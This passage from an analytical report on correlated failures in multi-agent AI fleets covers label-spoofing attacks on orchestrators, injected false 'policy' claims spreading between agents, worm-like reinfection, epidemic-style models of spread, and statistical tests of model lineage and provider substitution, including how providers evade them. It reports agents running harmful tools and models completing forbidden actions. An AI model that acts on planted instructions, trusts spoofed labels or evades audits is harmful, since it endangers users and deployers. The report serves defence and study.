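In one run, a user asked for help freeing disk space with a clean-up tool that would in fact delete every cache directory. The orchestrator let one subagent run the tool because it was labelled as a member of the orchestrator's own model family, though it was not. The subagent that did belong to that family was labelled as an outsider, and the orchestrator only asked it to inspect the script. Another subagent checked the result after the files were gone.

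Swapping the family labels made orchestrators nearly three times as likely to obtain the harmful response. This is good evidence that appearing to be a related model can affect trust, so an attacker may need only a false label. Some of the examples that Mao and colleagues describe in detail changed both the label and the group of subagents, so they illustrate the effect but can't be used to measure it.

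When another subagent contradicted the harmful response, orchestrators still acted on the harmful one in an average of 72% of cases across 16 combinations of model and software, with a range of 48% to 100%. The researchers recorded this outcome in only 760 of 27,826 runs, or less than 3%. Often no contradiction reached the orchestrator. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

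Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. A deployer could do this fairly easily within one system, but it is harder between companies, where an agent may have good reason to ask what it is dealing with. Any label given in that case needs supporting evidence.

### Would a mixed team be safer?

Trusting an agent more because it is labelled as the same family differs from being more likely to follow instructions from one's own model. The July incident cannot show whether agents have the second tendency, because it had no comparison group. Microsoft Research's platform had only OpenAI models. The model comparisons in *Mind Viruses* show which models are susceptible, but a team may be susceptible because its members are easily persuaded, because the infected agent is persuasive, or because the members and the infected agent are alike.

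An experiment could tell these apart only by varying the sender's and the receiver's models separately. Suppose it produced these infection rates for two models, X and Y.

| | Receiver on X | Receiver on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sender on X | 60% | 20% |
| Sender on Y | 50% | 10% |

An instruction spreads six times as well between two agents on X as between two on Y. It also spreads three times as well from X to X as from X to Y. Both comparisons seem to suggest that a shared model helps. But Y is equally resistant to both senders, allowing for the fact that X is 10 points more persuasive whoever receives its message. The effect of the match itself is the average rate for matching pairs minus the average for mixed ones:

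$$\frac{60 + 10}{2} - \frac{50 + 20}{2} = 0$$

In this example, replacing half of a team on X with agents on Y would reduce the spread, but only because Y is harder to infect. A team entirely on Y would reduce it further. If the match effect were large, mixing models would itself reduce the spread, and a deployer might accept a somewhat more susceptible model to get that benefit. The experimenter would have to hide the agents' family labels or assign them at random, because otherwise the agents' trust in a label could be mistaken for an effect of the model.

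## What do mathematical models of the spread predict?

Mathematical models can use the rate at which one agent passes an instruction to another to predict how far the instruction might spread through a fleet. Even if an experiment established that rate, a deployer with a thousand agents would still want to know whether the instruction would die out after reaching ten agents or reach most of them. The models can also describe common-cause failures.

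In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model both kinds of failure using methods adapted from the study of how banks fail together. They work at the US Federal Reserve, but the views in the paper are their own. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it is useful for seeing what the risk depends on, but not for estimating how large the risk is.

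### A fault that every agent shares

In the simplest model, the harm from agent $k$ in a given period is

$$L_k = a_k J + \xi_k$$

Here $J$ is a shock that hits the whole fleet, such as a bad update to the model. It equals $M$ with a small probability $p$ and is otherwise zero. The number $a_k$ is the agent's exposure to the shock, and $\xi_k$ is the harm from its own accidents, which are independent of other agents' accidents.

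Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst cases, set as a fixed share of all cases, because an ordinary average hides rare disasters. Suppose that share is 5%, every agent is fully exposed ($a_k = 1$), and the only harm is a shock that has a 1% chance of happening in any week and causes a loss of 1 per agent. In 1,000 weeks, about ten will have a shock, so the average weekly loss per agent is 0.01. The worst 5% is 50 weeks, ten with a shock and 40 with no loss, so the expected shortfall is 10/50 = 0.20.

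The number of agents doesn't affect this calculation, because they all fail in the same weeks. If each agent instead has an independent 1% chance of failing, a larger fleet has much milder bad weeks.

| Agents | Expected shortfall per agent, shared shock | Expected shortfall per agent, independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.012 |

With 10,000 independent agents, about 100 fail in a typical week and about 120 in one of the worst weeks, so the loss per agent stays close to 0.01. A shared shock makes all the agents fail at once, leaving none working to offset the losses.

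Nagaraj and Lee prove the general result. If the shock is rarer than the share of worst cases, $1 - \tau$, and the average exposure is 1, the expected shortfall of a very large fleet approaches

$$\frac{Mp}{1-\tau} + \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average harm from agents' own accidents. Adding agents cannot bring it any lower.

Moving half the agents to a second model does not lower the expected shortfall if that model has its own independent 1% chance of a shock each week. Shocks then happen about twice as often, but each one hits only half the agents, so the expected shortfall stays at 0.20. It would fall to 0.10 if the second model never had such a shock, but that model presumably has bad updates of its own.

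Diversity makes the worst weeks less severe. Over the worst 1% of weeks, rather than the worst 5%, the average loss falls from 1.00 with one model to about 0.50 with two. A deployer gains from this if losing half its agents is less than half as bad as losing all of them. That is probably true of a payments department that can run at half capacity for a day, but it may not be true where any single failure would be a catastrophe.

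Nagaraj and Lee model irreversible harm separately. They assume that a share $g$ of the fleet is exposed to the shock and can take an action that can't be undone, and that prevention of strength $c_3$ makes the shock less likely to trigger that action. The shock's contribution to the expected shortfall is proportional to $g(1 - c_3)$. With their illustrative numbers, the total expected shortfall is 0.304 if every agent is exposed and there is no prevention. Either halving the exposed share or adding prevention of half strength reduces the total to 0.157.

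Detection does not appear in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that it comes only after the action. They acknowledge that a reviewer who can block some of these actions in time would partly substitute for prevention.

### A fault that passes from agent to agent

For transmission, Nagaraj and Lee borrow a standard model of epidemics. Agents form a random network in which each has $c$ contacts on average. One agent becomes compromised, and every compromised agent gets a single chance to compromise each of its contacts, which succeeds with probability $q$. The branching ratio, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises, is

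$$\beta = cq$$

If each agent has six contacts and transmission succeeds 15% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.9. The first agent compromises 0.9 others on average, those compromise 0.81 more, and so on. The total comes to about ten agents, whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million.

If transmission succeeds 25% of the time, $\beta$ is 1.5. Each round of infections is then larger than the one before, until the compromised agents start to run out of contacts that are still clean. The share of the fleet that a large outbreak reaches, $S$, satisfies

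$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}$$

If a large outbreak reaches a fraction $S$ of agents, an average of $\beta S$ affected contacts would pass the fault to any given agent. The agent escapes only if none of them does, which has probability $e^{-\beta S}$, so $S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}$. For $\beta = 1.5$, a large outbreak reaches about 58% of agents. The chance that a fault starting in one randomly chosen agent causes a large outbreak is also about 58%. Otherwise, it dies out after reaching a few agents.

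The mathematical model assumes that the outcome of each contact is independent of the others, which is doubtful for agents that run on the same AI model. An instruction that works on one copy will probably work on most of the others. In the extreme case, a 15% chance of transmission could mean that 15% of malicious instructions work on every agent and the rest work on none. The average branching ratio is still 0.9, but for the instructions that work it is 6, and an outbreak reaches more than 99% of the fleet. Real agents fall between independence and this extreme, since an AI model's output varies from run to run. A deployer who tests many instructions should therefore look at how well the most effective ones spread, because the average branching ratio can be below 1 while the ratio for some instructions is far above it.

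### Dividing the fleet

A deployer can limit an outbreak by dividing the fleet into segments that have no contact with each other. With $m$ equal segments, Nagaraj and Lee show that an outbreak from one starting point can reach at most a share $S/m$ of the fleet. For $\beta = 1.5$, using four segments lowers this limit from 58% to about 15% of the fleet, although 58% of the agents in the segment where the outbreak starts still fail.

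The calculation assumes that agents have as many contacts after the division as before, all within their own segment. If agents instead lose their outside contacts, the division limits spread more, though those contacts may have been useful. An agent with six contacts spread evenly over the fleet would keep only about 1.5 of them. This lowers the branching ratio from 1.5 to about 0.4, so no large outbreak could occur even within a segment.

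The limit of $S/m$ holds only for a single starting point. An attacker who gets into all four segments can cause four outbreaks, which together reach the same 58% as before. A single poisoned package or altered web page can start all four at about the same time if agents in every segment install the package or read the page.

A division also has to cover every route between agents. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical routes, such as a shared password, from persuasion, in which a compromised agent simply asks another to do something and makes the request look authorised. If a compromised agent can pass the fault on by both routes however it was itself infected, the branching ratios add up:

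$$\beta = cq + c'p$$

where $c'$ is the number of agents it can message and $p$ is the chance that one of them complies. In their example, the technical routes alone give 0.8, which is safe. Messages add 0.4, and a large outbreak can then reach 31% of the fleet. An inspector who checked only the passwords and network connections would have approved it.

Adding the two numbers overstates the danger if an agent that has been persuaded to do something can pass on only the persuasive messages. In that case, an outbreak requires the number for at least one route to exceed 1 on its own. Nagaraj and Lee think the sum is usually the better guide where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action may be to write something that other agents will read.

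### Several model families

Dividing a fleet into segments reduces the number of agents that a compromised agent can reach. If an attack designed for one model fails on others, using a mix of models also reduces the chance that reaching those agents does any damage. Nagaraj and Lee make this point but do not calculate how many models a fleet would need. The example below does so with invented numbers.

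Suppose each agent has six contacts. An instruction passes between two agents of the same model family with probability 0.4, and between agents of different families with probability 0.05. If there are $n$ families of equal size and contacts mix evenly, then

$$\beta = 6\left[\frac{1}{n} \times 0.4 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) \times 0.05\right]$$

| Model families | Branching ratio | Share reached by a large outbreak |
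|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 88% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 47% |
| 3 | 1.0 | No large outbreak, but only just |
| 4 | 0.825 | No large outbreak |

A second family nearly halves the branching ratio, but this fleet still isn't safe until it has four.

Agents are unlikely to mix evenly, because a firm often runs all its agents on one model and those agents deal mostly with each other. If four of an agent's six contacts belong to its own family, the branching ratio with four families is 4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.7, and a large outbreak reaches 69% of agents. A market with four families is therefore much less protected if each workplace uses only one.

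Families are also rarely the same size. To account for this, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, replace the single branching ratio with a table. Each entry is the average number of agents in one family that a compromised agent in the same or another family compromises. The threshold depends on the table's spectral radius, which is the rate at which an outbreak grows once its mix of families is stable. Suppose 70% of agents in the example belong to one family and 10% to each of three others. A randomly chosen agent would compromise about 1.4 others, but the spectral radius is about 1.7 because the outbreak soon concentrates in the large family, where it spreads best.

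The safety of four equal families also depends heavily on the 0.05 figure for transmission between families. If it rises to 0.09, the branching ratio goes above 1 again. There are reasons to expect a figure above 0.05. Models from different companies share more mistakes than they would by chance, and Nagaraj and Lee point out that a persuasive request is written for a task rather than a particular model, so it may work equally well on all of them.

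### Agents that copy one another

In all these models, one agent harms another only by compromising it. An agent may also react to what others do, as an investor does who sells because everyone else is selling. Nagaraj and Lee add this by letting each agent take on a share $\lambda$ of the average harm from the others:

$$L_k = a_k J + \lambda \bar{L}_{-k} + \xi_k$$

Averaging over the whole fleet gives $\bar{L} = \bar{a}J + \lambda\bar{L} + \bar{\xi}$, where a bar means an average over agents. Moving the $\lambda\bar{L}$ to the left and dividing shows that the reaction multiplies the average harm by

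$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the harm doubles, and the expected shortfall in the worked example rises from 0.20 to 0.40. If agents share no shock, copying raises the average harm but does not make a large fleet's losses swing from week to week.

That changes if agents copy each other more in bad conditions. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which every agent runs on a different model and no shock is shared, but $\lambda$ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in the 3% of periods when conditions are bad. The average loss is 0.173 and the expected shortfall is 0.292. Adding more agents or models would not close this gap. Dividing the fleet into 16 groups that face bad conditions at different times removes about four fifths of it, but a market panic would hit all 16 groups at once.

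It is still an open question whether agents behave like this. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, who had language models play a trading game first played by finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, and so copied less. When told to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd in some situations where doing so was profitable. This suggests that $\lambda$ depends partly on the deployer's instructions. The result with no shared model requires $\lambda$ to rise under stress, which nobody has tested.

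### Errors that get more than one chance

Agents on a joint project read each other's work round after round, so an error that fails to convince an agent on Monday may succeed on Tuesday. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of one false claim in such a group. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1 - b\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

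The product runs over the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. $b$ is the chance that a message from an agent relying on the claim convinces agent $i$ (Xie and colleagues write it as $\beta$), and $\delta$ is the chance that a convinced agent drops the claim before the next round. The first part of the formula covers agents that keep believing the claim, and the second covers agents newly convinced by at least one message.

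While few agents believe the claim, it keeps growing if

$$b\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the network. If every agent reads the same number of others, $\rho(A)$ is simply that number. With six contacts and a 15% chance per message, the left side is 0.9. In the single-chance model that was low enough for an outbreak to die out, but here the claim spreads unless agents drop it more than 90% of the time in every round.

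Xie and colleagues tested the formula by planting a meaningless codeword in groups of five agents and running each layout 20 times for five rounds. The codeword reached between 82% and 100% of agents, and in the best fits $\delta$ was at most 0.025, so agents almost never dropped it. The curves match the data closely, but the researchers adjusted two numbers to fit four points on each curve, and many formulas would fit well that way. When they fitted the same formula to logs of realistic attacks, it was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

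The growth condition fails badly for one of Xie and colleagues' layouts, a one-way chain in which each agent reads only the one before it. The chain's spectral radius is zero, so the condition rules out growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of agents because passing it along once was enough. The researchers call their risk indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

They also planted a false notice about a data source in teams built with six popular frameworks. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on it, even in teams that included a reviewer. These teams had only three or four agents, so reaching every agent took only two or three transmissions. The result doesn't show that the same thing would happen with a thousand agents.

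These experiments also cast doubt on simpler models, because the infection rate depended heavily on where the error started. In a team built with LangGraph, where a supervisor hands out the work, the rate was 100% when the error started with the supervisor and 9.7% when it started with a worker. A random network has no supervisors, so its average number of contacts doesn't capture this difference. The July attack on Hugging Face was even less like a random network, because any agent that found the message board could read every post. With 1,200 readers, a post that persuades one reader in a thousand has a branching ratio above 1.

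The chance of transmission also depended on how the false claim was presented. When inserted without explanation, it infected the final result in few runs or none under most conditions. When the attackers presented it as company policy, it succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. An attacker will choose the presentation that works best, so a rate measured with ordinary errors is likely to be too low for a deliberate attack.

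Checking claims before they reach the next agent can lower the rate of spread. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with what the agent team has already confirmed, and sends contradicted claims back. In the LangGraph team, the fastest version of the filter cut the fitted $b$ from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of infected agents from 80% to 18%. The growth condition still held with the filter, so part of the improvement may have come from the run ending before the error could spread further.

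### How fast agents recover

The longer an agent stays compromised, the more opportunities it has to pass on a fault. The mathematical model from Wu and colleagues calculates the number of contacts by multiplying the rate at which a compromised agent reaches others by the average time it stays compromised. An agent that contacts two others an hour and stays compromised for three hours makes six contacts. If the deployer isolates it after 90 minutes, it makes only three, which halves the branching ratio without any change to the model or the network.

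Cleaning infected agents may not end an outbreak if they can be infected again. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects an outbreak in which each agent meets five others per cycle and transmission succeeds 40% to 84% of the time, depending on the agent's model. If deployers clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, about 95% of agents are infected at any time, even with the most resistant model. If they clean half, the infected share settles between 37% and 58%. The success rates come from tests, but the five contacts and the cleaning rates are assumptions. The projection also doesn't account for deployers fixing the weakness when they clean an agent, which would stop the same infection from returning.

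### Numbers nobody has measured

Every prediction so far depends on numbers that nobody has measured in a deployed fleet. Wu and colleagues come close to measuring one of them, $q$. They gave four models the record of an unfinished task in which an earlier agent was about to do something forbidden, and told them to continue. The models carried out the forbidden action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. Wu and colleagues warn against using these figures as $q$. The test does not measure how often agents receive such records in practice, or whether an agent that misbehaves then passes the behaviour on. One modified Qwen model wrote all the records, so the results cannot show whether related models influence each other more.

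Contact rates are no better known. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated workplaces where agents affect each other only through documents that their users exchange. On average, an agent received between 1.2 and 4.6 documents from other agents, depending on the workload, but the researchers invented the workloads.

The probability of a shock to the whole fleet may be the hardest number to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a deployer may have seen one such shock in its entire history, or none. If a deployer has run its agents for 200 weeks (almost four years) without one, the chance of a shock could still be 1.5% per week, because at that rate 200 weeks would pass without a shock about one time in twenty. In the worked example, the expected shortfall could then be anything from almost zero to 0.30.

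More data of the same kind would not reveal the mechanism either, since shared faults, infection and copying can all produce much the same total loss. Nagaraj and Lee suggest varying which agents can contact each other and comparing the results. A deployer could do this by blocking messages between agents in a randomly chosen half of its teams for a few months. If failures cluster just as much in those teams as in the others, messages are probably not the main cause, and the deployer should look for something that all the agents share.

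## How can one tell from outside that two agents use related models?

If agents keep failing together even after their deployer blocks the messages between them, they may share a model. A deployer knows which models it pays for, but it knows much less about what other firms' agents run on. A company can fine-tune a public model, rename it and claim to have built it from scratch. A reseller can charge for one model and run a cheaper one. Statistical tests can check some of these claims without the developer's cooperation.

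A lineage test starts by assuming that two models are unrelated, which is the null hypothesis. It then measures how similar they are and gives a p-value, the probability of a similarity at least that strong if the null hypothesis were true. A very small p-value is evidence that the models are related. Tests differ in how they define "unrelated" and in the access they require. Some require the full weights of both models, some require the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, and others require only the text it generates.

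### With full weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small calculating elements called hidden units. Swapping any two in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. If two models were trained independently, the closest match to the first model's unit 5 could be anywhere in the second. In a fine-tuned copy, it is usually still unit 5, because fine-tuning adjusts the units without moving them.

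In each layer, the test pairs the units of the two models so that the pairs are as similar as possible, then calculates the rank correlation between the paired units' positions. For independent models, this correlation should be near zero, and its exact distribution is known, so the test can compute a p-value. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The p-value for Llemma and Llama 2 was still below $10^{-307}$.

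The rate of false links is also exact, so at a threshold of 1% the test wrongly links 1% of independent pairs. But someone can hide a copy by shuffling its hidden units, which defeats the test without changing the model's output. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version. Many models calculate two numbers for each hidden unit and multiply them, so any shuffle that preserves the output has to move both numbers together. The second version matches the two models' units by the first number, matches them again by the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree.

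This version does not give exact p-values, although its scores for the 141 independent pairs were spread much as p-values would be. It can compare models of different sizes, so it works after pruning, which means removing parts of a model to make it smaller. Zhu and colleagues used it to work out which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when making Llama 3.2 3B. It also detected a related model after they had retrained one of its layers from scratch.

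Neither version of the test treats distillation as a link. A student model that started from its own random weights counts as independent, even if it was trained entirely on the other model's answers. The tests also can't distinguish a parent model and its child from two children of the same parent.

### With output probabilities

Some providers keep a model's weights private but report the probabilities of possible next tokens. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use these probabilities to look for traces of the order of a model's training text. Developers normally shuffle that text, and models memorize the later parts slightly better. A suspect model may therefore assign higher probabilities to passages the later they came in another model's training. Because the order was random, a model unconnected to that training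 run could show this pattern only by chance.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the training run. The test statistic is the rank correlation between each passage's position in training and the probability the suspect gives it. Some passages are easier for any model to predict, so the test first adjusts for the probabilities from an unrelated reference model.

The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large number of passages can make up for that. If $r$ is the correlation and $n$ the number of passages, then the distance from zero in standard errors is roughly

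$$z \approx r\sqrt{n}$$

A correlation of 0.01 often arises by chance across 10,000 passages ($z = 1$) but almost never across a million ($z = 10$).

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from the open Pythia and OLMo models, including some that developers had made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions, a simple form of merging. All but six had p-values of about $10^{-8}$ or less. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also found an apparent mistake in the public documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, which says the model trained on data without duplicates. The result suggests that it trained on the original data, duplicates included ($p \approx 10^{-60}$).

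The main obstacle is getting the parent model's training order, which few companies publish. The parent's developer can run the test itself, or disclose the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. If the suspect's provider returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from the model's answers. With three million prompts and one answer to each, Kuditipudi and colleagues still got a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model.

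Testing is much harder for someone who can only read what an agent has already written. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another needed only 320 tokens, but it required retraining copies of the parent model, and most of those experiments used tiny models trained only on simple stories. It also stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the parent had been trained on.

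### With text alone

Most outsiders can only send prompts to a model and read its replies. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, work with this limited access by comparing the first token that different models produce after the same random prompts. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", because almost every model will add "be", whether or not it is related to the others.

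Suppose C's owner buys a supposedly new model and wants to know whether it is a fine-tuned copy of A's base model. A tester sends 1,000 prompts to both, and they give the same next token on 480. This 48% means little without knowing how often unrelated models agree. The tester therefore sends the same prompts to three control models, which are definitely not ancestors of the new model. They agree with it on 41%, 38% and 36% of prompts. For each control, the test calculates

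$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar{\mu}(1-\bar{\mu})/T}}$$

where $\mu$ is the candidate parent's agreement with the new model, $\mu_i$ is the control's, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the two, and $T$ is the number of prompts. The p-value is the chance of a $z$ at least this large if the candidate and the control really agreed with the new model equally often.

| Control's agreement | $z$ | p-value | p-value must be below |
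|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 5.44 | 0.00000003 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 |
| 38% | 4.52 | 0.000003 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 |
| 41% | 3.15 | 0.0008 | 0.05 |

The thresholds in the last column come from the Holm–Bonferroni method, which corrects for the greater chance of a false positive when making three comparisons instead of one. The candidate passes all three, as required.

A tester with no particular parent in mind may try 20 candidates. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false link, the chance of at least one false link would be 64%. The simplest correction is to divide 0.05 by 20, which lowers the threshold to 0.0025. The largest p-value in the table, 0.0008, still passes. With 100 candidates, the threshold would be 0.0005 and that p-value would fail.

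Nikolić and colleagues instead find the candidate or control model that agrees most with the suspect. If it is a control, the test reports no parent. If it is a candidate, it counts as the parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more than every other model does. With 20 candidates and three controls, that means 22 comparisons, and the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 22, or about 0.0023.

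On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80–90% of the real links, and 90–95% of the links it reported were correct. The models had at most four billion weights each, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

### Why similar answers are weak proof of descent

The p-value in this test only shows that the suspect agrees with the candidate more than with the controls. Descent could explain this, but so could training on similar data or for the same specialised task. Using more prompts doesn't solve this problem. When Nikolić and colleagues raised the number from 500 to 2,000 on their more varied collection, the test found 77% of real links instead of 56%, but the share of reported links that were correct fell from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts made the test sensitive to weaker similarities, which were less often due to descent.

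Kuditipudi and colleagues give an example of two separately trained models that could be wrongly linked. Pythia-1.4b and pythia-1.4b-deduped were trained on nearly the same data and gave the same next token on 79.8% of prompts. Pythia-1.4b agreed with a model fine-tuned from it on only 77.1%, and with ten unrelated controls on 49–65%. The method of Nikolić and colleagues would classify the two Pythia models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from the Pythia models' own training data, which may have made them agree more than they would on random prompts.

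Related models can also look unrelated. Zhu and colleagues found that, by one measure of output probabilities, CodeLlama was less similar to Llama 2, the model it descends from, than two independently trained models were.

Well-chosen controls reduce false links. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the links that Nikolić and colleagues' test reported on the varied collection were correct. If the suspect is a coding model, the controls should include other coding models, or ordinary similarities between coding models will look like descent. But the tester often doesn't know what data a closed model was trained on, so can't be sure of finding a control with similar training.

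Scholars use shared errors to work out whether old manuscripts are related. Two copies with the same correct text may have different sources, but if they share an unusual error, one was probably copied from the other or both from the same source. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) apply this idea to language models. They look for multiple-choice questions that the parent model gets wrong, confidently and regardless of the order of the options, and whose wrong answer an unrelated model rarely chooses. They then count how often the suspected descendant chooses that answer.

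In one illustration, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original to 39 of 40 questions chosen in this way, while an unrelated model did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the fine-tuned version matched the original on 32 and the unrelated model on 21. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones. The related pairs covered several ways of altering a model, so the detection rate for any one of them, such as distillation, could be much lower. The 1% was measured on the models in the study and could be higher for two unrelated models with nearly identical training data.

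These tests look for a natural fingerprint, a pattern that a model acquired without anyone intending it. A developer can also plant a watermark before releasing a model, for example by training it to complete a secret random string. An unrelated model has almost no chance of completing the string, so a correct reply is strong evidence of descent. But anyone who learns the secret could train an unrelated model to give the same reply, and the method doesn't work for models released without a watermark. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning often destroyed the watermarks that a base model had learned to leave in its text.

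The four lineage tests can give different verdicts on the same pair of models, because they don't share a null hypothesis.

| Test | What the tester needs | Null hypothesis | Changes the test has coped with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Independent random starting weights | Long fine-tuning, pruning, retrained layers |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The parent's training order, the suspect's probabilities or text | The suspect is independent of the parent's training run | Fine-tuning, averaging of weights |
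| Nikolić and colleagues | Text from the suspect, the candidates and the controls | The suspect agrees with the candidate no more than with the controls | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| *Stemma* | The parent's probabilities, the suspect's text | No formal one; the threshold comes from unrelated pairs | Various changes to weights, prompts and settings |

### Is the provider running the model it names?

A reliable family tree of models doesn't help if the provider secretly runs a different model from the one it advertises. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. In another audit, 11 of 24 reseller services failed an identity check. In one case, the small open model GLM-4-9B appeared to be answering in place of GPT-5.

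Audits of this kind use the opposite null hypothesis, that the service runs exactly the model it names, so a small p-value is evidence of a difference. A large p-value doesn't prove that the models are the same, since the auditor may have asked too few questions to detect a difference.

Some of the flagged providers may have been honest. Providers often add their own instructions to a customer's prompt, which changes a model's text even though the weights are the same. Wang and colleagues tested five open models, each with three different system prompts. The standard text test that produced the figure of 11 out of 31 wrongly indicated a different model in 10 of the 15 trials, and another text test did so in 8. For three of the models, a system prompt containing only a space was enough to cause this error in the first test.

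Wang and colleagues propose checking a service's model by looking at which tools it chooses. They give the model a task and several tools that could do it, such as scheduling a meeting with a choice of three calendars. They present 20 such choices, 50 times each, and compare the results with those from a trusted copy of the model. To get a p-value, they repeatedly shuffle the labels showing which choices came from the service and which from the trusted copy, and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

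The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and gave one false alarm in the 15 trials with altered prompts. It accepted seven of nine commercial services, while the two text tests accepted one and two respectively. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

Tool choices are also some evidence of lineage. Three Hermes models, made by fine-tuning three different base models with the same recipe, each chose tools more like its own base model than like the other two. However, related models can also choose tools quite differently. The choices of a Qwen model trained to reason at length were about 14 times as far from those of its four relatives as the relatives' choices were from each other.

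Other audits test what a model knows. *KBF* (2026) reports that questions near the limits of a model's knowledge detected all 155 substitutions that would have made financial sense for a provider, with no false alarms for 16 services running the right model. That is encouraging, but 16 is a small sample. A test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still correctly pass all 16 about one time in twenty.

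### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can also send some requests to the model it advertises and the rest to a cheaper one. Wang and colleagues simulated this by mixing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini. Their test detected the mixing when GPT-4o answered 40% of the requests, but not when it answered half. They argue that this limits a dishonest provider's gains, but saving money on half of all requests is still quite a large gain.

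*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for providers that use a substitute model for only some requests. Changing the provider's settings or instructions tends to make the whole batch of answers more or less surprising for the advertised model, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. According to the paper, other methods that allow for the same legitimate settings can't detect a substitute in 10% of 200 requests. An audit of that size costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes of computing. Calculating how surprising each answer is requires the advertised model's probabilities, so the test works mainly for open models.

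Once an auditor has found a mismatch, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) offers a way to estimate which substitute model the provider uses and how often. The method compares the provider's answers with those expected from various mixtures of the advertised model and possible substitutes, then selects the mixture that fits best. The method can identify a substitute only if the auditor included it among the candidates.

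### An agent is harder to question than a model

All the tests that use prompts need hundreds or thousands of answers. These may be hard to get from purchasing agent C, which may accept only invoices and order confirmations, and whose code may discard everything the model writes except the instruction to pay. *Stemma* counts an unusable answer as a mismatch, so code that blocks quiz questions could make a closely related model look unrelated.

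C may also use a cheap model to read emails and a better one to approve payments. A test then identifies the model that answered the question, which may not be the one that would approve a forged invoice. Two agents may also behave alike for reasons other than the model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* points out that similar output can come from the weights, later training, prompts, sampling settings or a combination of them.

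A tester will therefore often need C's owner to provide direct access to the model. If the owner will cooperate, a signed record of where the model came from may be simpler than a statistical test.

A provider could try to cheat on these tests. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the provider isn't adapting to their tests, and so does *Stemma*. Wang and colleagues attacked their own test by training a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 known questions. The small model passed as the larger one on those questions but failed on 12 new ones. An auditor should therefore keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

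### After a match

If a test links C's new model to A's, C's model may descend from A's, or both may descend from an earlier model. The training-order test can narrow this down by linking a model to a particular training run, but agreement between two models' answers doesn't show which model came first.

Common descent also doesn't show that C's model has the fault that made A pay the fraudster. Fine-tuning may have removed the fault from C's model, or A's model may have acquired it in training after the two lines separated. Zhu and colleagues' second test can sometimes show which layers two models share, but this helps only if someone knows which layers cause the fault.

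The match gives C's owner a good reason to test the model promptly on forged emails like the one that fooled A. If no test finds a link, the owner should still try the emails at some point, since the weight test doesn't detect distillation.

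## How can a fault be traced to its source, and what records would help?

Tests that compare two models don't help when the fault is in copied code. Some coding agents now rewrite their own programs and reuse functions that other agents wrote, often without recording where a function came from. A dangerous function that an auditor finds in one agent may have come from a second agent, which copied it from a third. If the fault was inherited, every other agent that copied the function needs the repair too, but a fault that arose independently may need repairing only where the auditor found it.

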